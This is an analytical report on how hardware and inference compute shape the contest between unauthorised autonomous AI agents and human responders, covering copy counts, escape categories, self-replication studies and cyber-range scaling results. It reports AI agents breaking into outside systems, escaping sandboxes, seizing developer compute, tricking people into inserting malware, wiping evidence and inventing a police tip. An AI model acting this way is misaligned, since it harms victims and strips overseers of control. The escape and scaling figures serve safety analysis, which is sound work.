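# How access to advanced compute changes the balance between autonomous AI systems and human responders

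## What is being compared, and why compute matters

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software, so its hardware limits how much work it can do. The people who have to stop such a system when it causes harm are limited by their staff, hours and tools. Better hardware lets the system do more work, but it doesn't increase what the responders can do unless they also obtain hardware and AI.

Until recently, conflict between autonomous AI systems and human responders was largely theoretical. During 2026 the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their systems had entered the computers of outside organisations during tests. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of such systems could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked machines under common control), according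 to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Sceptics pointed to hardware limits, replying that AI models are too large to move around efficiently and would struggle to find enough computing power to run on their own, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026).

### The two sides

An autonomous AI system, usually called an agent, is a model that plans and acts over many steps without a person approving each one. It uses ordinary tools such as a command line, a web browser and a place to write and run code. This report covers agents that act without authorisation, meaning that the person who set the task did not ask for the action, or the owner of the computer did not permit it.

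That definition does not depend on motive, although much of the public argument in 2026 was about motive. Vishal Misra, a professor of computing, said in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) that the agents had done what their training taught them and that lax security was to blame. Fortune (2026) published a similar complaint about the phrase "going rogue". The critics may well be right about the cause, but someone still has to stop the intrusion, and an agent pursuing a test score uses up chips and responders' time just as one with its own aims would.

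Responders are the people who detect, contain and repair the damage: a company's security team, the cloud provider that rents out the machines, the AI developer, and public authorities. In the baseline case, they have only conventional tools, meaning security software and procedures that do not rely on advanced AI agents, such as machine logs, alerts for suspicious patterns, firewalls, software patches and account suspensions. Some of these work very fast, and a firewall can block a connection in milliseconds. The response slows down when someone has to read an alert, work out what it means and get permission to take a server offline.

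The system can outpace the responders in two ways. It may reach its objective, such as stealing a database, before anyone detects and contains it. It may also create incidents faster than the responders can close them, so the backlog grows even when the team handles each one competently. Containing an incident means cutting off the system's access or hardware so that the activity stops; repair can come later.

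### Models, tokens and chips

The model inside an agent is a mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine its output, and a capable model has billions of them. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who has those files and suitable hardware can run the model without help from the company that made it.

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It typically produces them one at a time, and each requires a new calculation using the model's weights. An agent also acts by writing tokens. To explore a network, for example, it writes a scanning command, reads the output and writes the next command. The hardware's output in tokens per second therefore roughly indicates how fast the agent works, though the agent also spends time waiting for programs and networks to respond.

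Compute means both the processing hardware that trains or runs a model, including its memory and connections, and the work that hardware does. It is called training compute when it is used to make a model and inference compute when it is used to run one. Training a leading model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, whereas one copy of the finished model may need only a handful of data-centre chips, and a small model fits on a single good graphics card. An agent acting outside its authorisation needs only inference compute to carry on, so a stock of chips far too small to train a capable model can still be enough to keep it running.

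Compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and a chip with twice its processing rate counts as two H100-equivalents. The measure is rough. A thousand home computers might equal a substantial number of H100s by this measure and still run a large model badly, because they have to pass data to one another over household internet connections.

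Leading developers keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access by the token. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. This makes a large difference to an agent trying to get away from its developer, because it would have to steal closed weights but could download open ones.

An agent also needs a harness, the ordinary program that passes the model's commands to a computer and feeds the results back. The harness is small and runs on almost anything, so the compute an agent depends on is the hardware that runs the model's weights. An agent can operate from a hacked laptop while every token comes from its developer's data centre, and such an agent stops if the developer refuses to serve it.

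### What compute buys

More compute can buy more copies of a model, faster copies, or longer reasoning on each task.

Copying is simple because the weights are files, so ten sets of chips can run ten copies, each with its own job. Behaviour that is rare in any single run is also more likely to appear when there are many runs. *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude reached the live systems of real organisations. If conditions stay the same, an operator with enough chips for a million runs should expect this to happen dozens of times, though it would be unlikely to happen in a hundred runs.

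Each copy runs faster with better chips or more of them. The gain tapers off because chips that share a model spend part of their time exchanging data, and more hardware on the attacker's side doesn't make the victim's server respond sooner. Longer reasoning means the model writes out more intermediate working before it acts, or tries an approach, checks the result and tries again. These uses all draw on the same pool of chips, so a chip busy with one long chain of reasoning has less capacity for other copies.

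Compute helps an agent gain access only indirectly, by letting it examine more software and so find more flaws. An agent on an isolated machine stays there, however many tokens it produces, until it finds a flaw or someone leaves a way out. UA.News' *Autonomous AI Could Spread Over the Internet* (2026) says that AI spreading between devices still needs a way in, the right permissions and a means of transmitting data. In practice, people have often supplied the opening. In Anthropic's six runs, Claude had internet access because of a misconfiguration at Irregular, the firm that ran the tests with Anthropic, although Claude's instructions said there was none.

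Compute also does not give an AI agent direct control over the physical world. The agent has to act through networked machines or through people, who are slow and sometimes suspicious. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* describes an Anthropic model that invented an anonymous tip about a homicide and sent it to the Philadelphia police, but whatever followed depended on police officers.

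The third gap is judgement that the model lacks. If a model succeeds at a task once in a hundred attempts on average, a hundred independent attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The real chance is probably lower, because copies of the same model tend to fail in the same places. If the model never succeeds, more attempts don't help. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's own tests. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the separate steps of copying themselves to another machine, but made mistakes when they had to string the steps together. GLM-5.2, a stronger open-weight model, completed the whole sequence in a simplified setting. More hardware might have let the small models make more attempts, but it would not have made them as capable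 as GLM-5.2.

### Four places the weights can run

Who can switch the system off, and how much it can do in the meantime, depend on whose hardware it is using.

An agent running on its developer's hardware has excellent chips but a single point of failure, because the developer can end the process if someone notices a problem. According to the dates in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July 2026, six days after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, had ended. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in the same article that the agents took control of a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. On his account, OpenAI had the means to shut the machines down but for a while did not fully control them.

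When an AI agent uses rented or stolen cloud hardware, its weights run in a third party's data centre. The agent either pays for the machines or uses a customer's stolen credentials. The chips may be as good as the developer's. The cloud provider can suspend the account, and it has billing records and perhaps a know-your-customer check (verification of a customer's identity) to help it find which account to suspend. But it may not know that an AI system is using the account.

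Consumer machines are home computers, phones and household devices. They have little computing power and poor connections, but they have many owners, few of whom monitor them. Zhou and Freeman say that an AI system spreading over such devices would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point of control. They also expect its population to grow slowly, taking days to double.

The last case is hardware that the system itself controls. The system has administrator rights on these machines and runs its own copy of the weights on them. It might have broken into them or acquired them through a human intermediary. This category overlaps with the others, since a hijacked television box is also consumer hardware. It is listed separately because responders can't ask a provider to suspend an account. They have to find each machine and then clean it, disconnect it or seize it.

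### Breaking in, breaking out and lasting escape

News reports in 2026 used "escape" for several different events, which Sourbut (2026) separates in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*. Breaking in is unauthorised entry into someone else's system, which human criminals do every day. Breaking out is leaving the environment in which the developer meant to confine the agent. Writing in October, Sourbut counted both as having already happened and treated full escape and infiltration by an AI insider as hypothetical but perhaps near. Beyond a breakout, a full or lasting escape requires a copy of the weights to keep running on hardware from which the developer cannot remove it.

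Break-ins were the most common type of incident. Besides the three organisations that Claude reached, Tribune Online lists three companies whose systems a Google Gemini model entered in May by guessing passwords and using exposed credentials. It also lists an Australian government Medicare statistics portal that an OpenAI research agent got into in June. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that agents in its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, the agents tried to trick humans into putting malware into an open-source project. Fortune adds that some created fake profiles and wiped the evidence afterwards.

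An agent can break into other people's systems without escaping a sandbox, and it can escape a sandbox without attacking anyone else's systems. Claude could reach the internet because no barrier was in place. It published a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and within about an hour 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, as Miner notes. Researchers at Pillar Security found that an agent inside the coding tool Cursor could write a command into a configuration file, which the editor, running outside the sandbox, would then execute. This lets the agent break out onto the user's own computer without attacking an outside victim, and it takes almost no compute. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents both escaped their sandbox and broke into outside systems.

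Evidence for lasting escape comes from laboratories. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype virus, built by a team from Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere, that uses an AI model to compromise computers and then runs the model on their graphics processors to plan the next infection. In separate tests, end-to-end success at self-replication rose within twelve months from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Reuters reports in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* that the tests behind that forecast left out some of the security steps a real target would have. Ciaran Martin, who used to head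 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Geo News that running a small model on cheap televisions does not make a security crisis. He has a point about the present, but the rise from 6% to 81% is a reason to doubt that it will hold for long.

How hard an event is to interrupt also matters to the broader idea of "loss of control", which has no agreed definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, grade such events by severity and by persistence, or how hard the harm is to stop. Their lowest grade, deviation, causes some damage but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control is very damaging and very hard, though possible, to stop. Strict loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. The incidents of 2026 look like deviations on this scale. An agent that kept itself running on scattered hardware would score higher on persistence, even if it did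 little harm at first.

No such agent was publicly known by the end of November 2026. Investigators traced that month's outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator to a software bug, a network-capacity problem and a router installation, IBTimes UK reports, although the homeland security secretary repeated a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email but had never run them, according to Hindustan Times. Miner's survey, dated 30 November, sorts the year's escape stories into an exploited flaw in a test environment, misconfigured tests, agents whose files a trusted program later ran, and a controlled study. None of these involved a system sustaining itself on its own hardware.

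## How chips become copies, speed and working hours

An AI system that ran on its own hardware would first need enough memory to hold its weights. A chip calculates with numbers from the fast memory beside its processor, and a model that doesn't fit there runs very slowly or not at all. The size of the weights follows from a simple formula:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

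At 8 bits per parameter, the weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up 1,000 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so holding the weights takes at least 13 chips, not counting working memory. Quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits with some loss of quality, reduces that number. At 4 bits, the same weights take up 500 GB and fit on seven chips.

One trillion parameters is a realistic model size. Kimi K2.6, the standard example in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI, has one trillion parameters and was the most capable open-weight model on Epoch's capability index in May 2026. In *Agentic Inference Costs*, the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis track the cost of running Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion. At 4 bits per parameter, these would need at least six and ten H100s respectively.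 Outsiders know less about the size of closed models, though Epoch AI guesses from prices that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6.

A 2026 estimate puts a first deployment of highly autonomous cyber-capable agents at tens to hundreds of H100s, assuming a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters. Such agents could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without supervision. The memory formula gives a similar range, from 13 chips for one trillion parameters at 8 bits to 125 for ten trillion. The estimate is therefore close to the minimum needed to load such a model once or a few times. Many agents can share one set of weights, so a deployment of this size is not limited to one or a few agents.

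### Why a hundred copies cost little more than one

To write a token, the chips must move the weights that the token uses from memory to the processors. When only a few copies are running, this takes longer than the arithmetic, and it limits how fast any one copy can write:

tokens per second for one copy = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A standard server holds eight H100s, which together have 640 GB of memory and can read 26.8 terabytes (TB) per second, according to SemiAnalysis's *Chip Specifications*. If a 4-bit, trillion-parameter model had to read all 500 GB of its parameters for each token, one copy could write at most 54 tokens per second. Kimi K2.6 is a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token, about 32 billion parameters in all. It therefore reads only 16 GB per token, which raises the maximum to nearly 1,700 tokens per second.

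Real hardware falls well short of this. Epoch AI fitted its formulas to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's design. The fit was best with chips reaching 30% of their rated bandwidth and losing 5 milliseconds at every step. With those corrections, each token takes about 7 milliseconds on the eight-chip server, so the copy writes around 140 tokens per second.

Measured speeds are of the same order of magnitude. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* reports 216 tokens per second for a single stream from DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300 chips, which are newer than the H100. Better software can raise this speed. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a program that reached up to 500 tokens per second per user on one server, running a model with 744 billion parameters. But memory bandwidth has grown two- to threefold with each chip generation, while memory latency, the delay before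 data starts to arrive, has not improved. Future hardware should therefore increase total output more than the speed of one copy.

Batching increases total output because once a chip has fetched a weight, it can apply it to a hundred tasks almost as quickly as to one. The copies in a batch share a single set of weights, but each has its own task and its own record of what it has read and written. Batching also helps responders, because switching off one server stops every copy on it.

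Epoch AI's formula for a rack of 72 GB200 chips, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, shows how much total output rises when many copies share the rack. Before any correction for real-world losses, the rack takes 868 + 0.5B milliseconds to write 1,000 tokens for each of B copies. One copy would get about 1,150 tokens per second. With 869 copies, each would still get about 770, and the rack's total output would be around 667,000 tokens per second, nearly 580 times as much as with one copy. Beyond that point, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and extra copies only slow the others down.

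The 580 should not be taken literally, because the formula assumes that a lone copy reads every weight, which a mixture-of-experts model does not do, and leaves out the fixed delays that dominate when only one copy is running. In the runs that Morph cites, 64 simultaneous streams of DeepSeek V4 Pro produced 40 tokens per second each, or 2,560 together. This is about twelve times the single-stream figure, although the 64 streams ran on the slightly older B200 chip. Epoch AI's corrected estimate for a full GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 is 400,000 tokens per second, which is partly extrapolated because even the largest test runs used systems much smaller than a whole rack.

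### Eight chips and a thousand chips

At 4 bits, the weights of Kimi K2.6 take up 500 GB of the memory on a server with eight H100s, which leaves 140 GB. Each copy of the model needs part of that for its KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token in its context (the text it is currently working with) so that the model does not have to recompute them. By Epoch AI's figures, the cache takes about 0.28 GB at 8,000 tokens, and therefore about 0.9 GB at 25,000 tokens, the average length of a coding agent's request, and 4.5 GB at 128,000.

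A hundred copies with 25,000-token contexts need 88 GB for their caches, which fits in memory. At each step the server reads 588 GB of weights and caches, which takes 73 milliseconds at 30% of rated bandwidth. The fixed delay brings the step to 78 milliseconds, so each copy writes about 13 tokens per second and all of them together write 1,280. Twenty copies with 128,000-token contexts need almost the same memory and run at the same speed per copy, so together they produce a fifth as much.

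These figures assume that the server runs day and night, that every copy always has something to write, and that reading input takes no server time because the cache already holds it. The last assumption is more realistic than it may seem, since an agent mostly rereads its own growing history. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that in *AgentX*, a benchmark built on coding agents' work, the cache already held over 95% of the input. The estimate for the larger installation assumes 125 such servers, each with its own set of weights and no need to exchange data with the others.

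Converting tokens into human hours requires a further assumption, which is the weakest in the calculation. A person talking at 150 words a minute produces roughly 12,000 tokens an hour, so 12,000 tokens could count as an hour of thinking aloud. Agents produce more tokens than that. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees used about one million output tokens each per working day, or 125,000 an hour over eight hours. If agents did as much work with those tokens as the employee did, an hour of human work would take about ten times as many tokens as the first assumption implies.

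| Hardware | Context per copy (tokens) | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total | Human hours per day at 12,000 tokens an hour | Human hours per day at 125,000 tokens an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 25,000 | 1 | 140 | 140 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 8 H100s | 25,000 | 100 | 13 | 1,280 | 9,200 | 880 |
| 8 H100s | 128,000 | 20 | 13 | 255 | 1,800 | 180 |
| 1,000 H100s | 25,000 | 12,500 | 13 | 160,000 | 1.15 million | 110,000 |
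| 1,000 H100s | 128,000 | 2,500 | 13 | 32,000 | 230,000 | 22,000 |

On the most favourable assumptions, one server does the work of 1,150 people on eight-hour shifts. If contexts are long, agents generate a lot of text and copies spend half their time waiting, it does the work of 11. On the same two sets of assumptions, the thousand-chip installation does the work of between about 1,400 and 144,000 people. This hundredfold range is too wide for planning a defence, but even the low estimate of 1,400 is larger than many companies' entire security team.

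Storing the weights at 8 bits instead of 4 raises the minimum hardware from one server to two but has less effect on output. The two servers can hold 200 copies at about the same speed if the link between them is fast enough. Newer chips increase output a great deal. Epoch AI's estimates imply that a thousand GB200s (about 14 racks) could generate roughly 1.7 million tokens per second at 25,000-token contexts, enough for up to 48,000 copies at 35 tokens per second each. That is ten times the H100 total. Some of the gain comes from software, because the estimates include speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass.

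All of these figures measure the volume of text, and only tests can show how far extra tokens raise the success rate.

### What breaks the conversion

Agents' contexts keep growing. The AgentX benchmark includes contexts of up to one million tokens, and Quilici and colleagues say that long tasks with many turns now dominate the traffic on commercial inference hardware. With a cache like Kimi K2.6's, one million tokens would take 35 GB, and the eight-chip server would have room for three such copies instead of a hundred. Epoch AI estimates that the output of the world's stock of Blackwell chips falls from 20 billion tokens per second to 500 million when the input grows from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. Operators can shorten contexts by having agents summarise their work and discard the rest, but an agent that has discarded a password or the layout of a network may have to find it again.

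Links between chips matter once a model is too large for a single server. Each chip in an H100 server can exchange 450 GB per second with the others in that server, but only 50 GB (400 gigabits) per second with other servers. Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts* found that eight-chip systems hit a "scaling ceiling" when a large model such as DeepSeek-R1 had to run across more than one of them, because chips sat waiting for data. Nvidia's 72-chip racks avoid much of this waiting by putting all the chips on one fast network.

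Some steps have to happen in order. An intruder needs a password before it can use an account, and has to see what the account can reach before choosing the next target. If a tenth of a job is sequential, no number of copies can finish the whole job more than ten times faster than one copy. Only a faster copy can shorten the sequential part. A chain of reasoning 100,000 tokens long takes more than two hours at 13 tokens per second and about 12 minutes at 140. To reach the higher speed, the operator has to give the whole server to one copy, which cuts the server's total output by nearly 90%. An attacker racing a response team through one network might accept that loss, but one trying thousands of weakly defended targets would rather run many copies at the slower speed.

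Waiting for outside systems wastes capacity. While an agent waits ten minutes for a network scan to finish, it generates no text, but its cache still occupies memory that another copy could use. The server can move the cache to slower storage and bring it back later, but this adds a delay. If each copy waits half the time and the server cannot run other copies during the waits, the human-hours figures in the table halve.

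Coordination gets harder as the number of copies grows. Suppose 100 copies each write a 200-token progress note and read everyone else's. Each copy then reads 19,800 tokens, which takes up about 80% of a 25,000-token context before it has done any work. With 12,500 copies, the notes would come to 2.5 million tokens per reader. A large group would have to divide into teams and pass on summaries, as human organisations do, and would lose time and detail. How much this matters depends heavily on the task. Copies that each attack an unrelated company hardly need to communicate, but copies inside one company's network can lock each other out or set off alarms that expose the rest.

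### Why operations per second mislead

People usually compare chips by floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the rate at which they do arithmetic, and H100-equivalents are based on this measure. It works fairly well for training but can be badly wrong for running agents. For example, the closely related H200 does arithmetic at the same rate as the H100, but it has 141 GB of memory and reads 4.8 TB per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, compared with the H100's 80 GB and 3.35 TB per second.

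In the eight-chip example, that extra memory leaves room for 600 copies with 25,000-token contexts instead of 100. By the same formula, each copy generates nearly 11 tokens per second and the server about 6,400, five times the H100 server's output, even though the two servers have the same FLOP/s. Most of the gain comes from the memory left over once the weights are loaded, which rises from 140 GB to 628 GB.

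*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which adds memory and chip-to-chip communication to the comparison. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. Its standard task has 262,000 tokens of context already cached and about 1,000 new tokens per request, according to a Russian technology site (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). By this measure, one GB300, a Blackwell chip, does the work of eight H200s, although its advantage in 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller.

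The choice of measure also affects estimates of the world's hardware. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents, summed across all AI chips sold, grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Blackwell chips accounted for about 73% of the capacity to run agents but only half of the arithmetic capacity. Estimating how many agents could run from arithmetic capacity alone would have missed much of that year's growth.

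The index ignores how mature the software is and how efficiently a particular model runs. In a check with the newer Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered only about half the throughput the index predicted. The jump from the H200's generation to Blackwell was unusually large. Epoch AI expects a gain of about 2.2 times per chip from the next step, to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform.

### From training a model to running a population

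The hardware used to produce a model can then run many copies of it. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) considered what would happen if software held back human-level AI, contrary to the argument, then popular among futurists, that cheap hardware would bring it within decades. Hardware would keep getting cheaper while researchers looked for the right program, so whoever found it could immediately run it on an enormous number of machines. In a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg concluded that an early transition of this kind would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one, if one happens at all.

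In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the argument's best-known figure, hundreds of millions of copies. Suppose, for example, that training takes 10³⁰ operations and each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, enough to run about 317 million copies for a year.

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI's overview of its findings. That is a 2,000th of 10³⁰. Kimi K2.6 uses about 64 billion operations per token, counting two for each active parameter and excluding attention to earlier text. With as many operations as Grok 4's training used, a model like Kimi could therefore generate about 8 × 10¹⁵ tokens, equivalent to 19 million copies writing 13 tokens per second for a year.

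Even 19 million is too high, because the division assumes that arithmetic is the only limit. At 40% of their peak 16-bit rate, 100,000 H100s would need about five months to carry out the same training run. Loaded as in the eight-chip example, the same chips could run 1.25 million copies for those five months, which is equivalent to half a million for a full year. The division therefore overstates the number of copies nearly fortyfold on this hardware. Blackwell chips would narrow the gap because they have more memory.

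Stronger models would reduce the count further. Kimi K2.6 is cheap to run for its size and scores eight points below GPT-5.5 on Epoch's capability index. GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token, and Epoch AI guesses that half of its price is profit. If so, each GPT-5.5 token takes nearly four times as much computing, and the same hardware would run about 330,000 copies instead of 1.25 million. But Epoch AI also reports that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, so the hardware that runs 330,000 copies of a leading model today may run millions of equally capable ones within a year or two.

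Hundreds of millions of copies become possible if we count the world's chips instead of one developer's, which is closer to the case Shulman and Sandberg had in mind. Epoch AI estimates that all Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 500 million to 20 billion tokens per second, enough for 14 million to 570 million copies of Kimi K2.6 writing 35 tokens per second each. The top figure requires short contexts and every one of those chips. Epoch's later estimate of how many AI agents could soon exist, which Stewart (2026) summarises in *The Epoch Brief*, has an upper bound of nearly two billion, assuming they run on cheap models. A cheap model may be able to write phishing emails or exploit known software flaws but still fail at a long intrusion, so the estimate is not a count of expert hackers.

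Writers on automated AI research usually assume that the AI copies will be both numerous and fast. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives an illustration that starts with 30,000 expert-level AIs, each thinking at 30 times human speed. If human speed is taken to be speaking pace, each copy would generate about 100 tokens per second. An eight-H100 server could run about two copies of Kimi K2.6 at that rate, so 30,000 copies would need about 120,000 H100s. That is the size of a large training cluster, so the illustration is demanding but not absurd. The same chips could run about 1.5 million copies at 13 tokens per second.

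A developer's chips are also rarely idle. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them is growing 3.4-fold. Anthropic has already cut customers' quotas at peak hours. An AI system that took over a large share of these chips would displace paying customers or planned training runs, and people would notice, though perhaps not quickly.

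The training argument therefore applies mainly to a system that is still inside its developer's data centres, as OpenAI's agents were in July 2026. A system that escaped with only its weights would start with whatever hardware it could find. One server with eight H100s could run 20 to 100 copies of a model like Kimi K2.6.

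## What extra inference compute adds in tests of cyber attack

To test whether extra tokens make an attack more likely to succeed, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts AI agents on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attacks. It records how far they get within a token budget, the maximum number of tokens an agent may use on one attempt. The budget counts the history that an agent keeps rereading, so a budget of 100 million tokens produces far less than 100 million tokens of new text.

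### Two simulated networks

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tests seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two ranges (simulated networks). "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI first estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete the attack, then raised the estimate to 20. "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system (the computers that run machinery) and has seven steps.

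With 10 million tokens per attempt on the company network, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no special skill from the operator. The best single run reached step 22, which is 69% of the steps but only about 6 of the 14 hours an expert would need, because the remaining steps take longer. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never completed more than three.

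These averages come from few runs. AISI ran Opus 4.6 ten times with 100 million tokens, but several other models only five times. It did not test GPT-4o above 10 million tokens.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. In April 2026, it completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts at 100 million tokens and averaged 22 steps overall, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The other seven attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, not many more than Opus 4.6.

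AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had initially announced 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The US standards agency NIST reports that the open-weight model Kimi K3 has since finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average. NIST puts the two best closed models at 6 and 7 out of 10.

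Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model with a true success rate of 45% would succeed 3 times or fewer in about a quarter of such tests, and 6 times or more in another quarter. The rise from 3 to 6 between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be due to chance, although the result on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

### Each doubling adds about the same amount

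AISI and the testing firm Irregular also studied narrower tasks, in which an agent has to find and exploit a weakness in a single target. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. A tool condensed the agent's history so that it could keep working beyond its context window. Each time the budget doubled, the average success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points. This is a log-linear rule:

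success rate = a + b × log₂(token budget)

Here *b* is the gain from each doubling, and *a* sets the starting level. A tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, so if each doubling adds 5 points, ten times the budget adds about 17. Five points is realistic, since AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or 5.4 points per doubling.

The table assumes a 5% success rate at 10 million tokens and a gain of 5 percentage points each time the token budget doubles, so each further 5-point gain requires doubling the cost. The price of $0.85 per million tokens is based on AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in which a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost $85.

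| Token budget | Cost of one attempt | Success rate | Cost of each extra percentage point | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $8.50 | 5% | – | $170 |
| 20 million | $17 | 10% | $1.70 | $170 |
| 40 million | $34 | 15% | $3.40 | $227 |
| 80 million | $68 | 20% | $6.80 | $340 |
| 160 million | $136 | 25% | $13.60 | $544 |

The first extra percentage points of success cost $1.70 each, and the last cost $13.60 each. The most expensive attempt in the table still costs less than a few hours of a security consultant's time, so attackers can afford these budgets despite diminishing returns. Diminishing returns matter more to someone hoping to reach near-certain success just by buying more tokens. At the same rate, going from 25% to 75% would take another ten doublings, or about $139,000 per attempt.

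In July 2026 researchers offered an explanation for the rule in AISI's *More compute, more capability*. The longer a task takes a person, the more tokens an agent needs for it. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions and a week's work takes billions. A larger token budget therefore lets an agent complete longer tasks. If the tasks in a test are spread fairly evenly over these scales, every tenfold increase in the budget lets the agent complete a similar additional share of them.

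Models can solve some tasks only with a large token budget. They needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks, and up to 50 million for some of these. That is only a handful of the 96 tasks in the full suite, but all of them would have appeared too hard for the models in a test capped below 10 million tokens. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

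Extra compute helps with some kinds of work more than others. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%, but on HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent can run its attack code, see that it fails and try a correction, but it has no comparable way to check a medical answer. AISI also cites results from METR, a research non-profit, suggesting that very large budgets do not help with every software task.

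### One long attempt or many short ones

An attacker can use a large compute budget for one long attempt or divide it among many short ones. Many short attempts can make at least one success likely, even when each is unlikely to work. If each succeeds 2% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is 64% after 50 attempts (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) and about 87% after 100.

Splitting tokens across several short attempts can work better than one long attempt, but only if a short attempt can succeed at all. On the figures in the table, ten independent attempts with 10 million tokens each would give a 40% chance of at least one success, whereas one attempt with 100 million would succeed about 22% of the time. On The Last Ones, however, ten attempts with 10 million tokens each would very probably all fail, because models have needed at least 30 million to finish. In a long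 attempt, the agent can build on what it has found, such as a password or a map of the network, whereas an agent starting afresh has to find these again.

Time also affects the choice, because extra chips do little to speed up a single long attempt. Someone with a thousand chips and one day would therefore have to run many attempts in parallel, while a single server running for several months could complete a few very long ones.

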